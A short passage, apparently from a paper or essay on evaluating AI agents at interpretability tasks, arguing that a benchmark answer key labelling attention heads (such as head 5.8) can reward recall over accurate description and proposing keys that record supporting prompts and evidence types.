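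Treating the labels as correct can therefore reward an agent for recalling them and penalize it for giving a more accurate description. For example, the answer key lists head 5.8 as an ordinary induction head, but Wang and colleagues called it "fuzzy". An agent that correctly reported how little attention 5.8 gives to the token after S1 might lose points. A better key would record which prompts support each label and whether the evidence comes from attention, patching or weights, so that a grader could distinguish a wrong answer from an answer to a different question.
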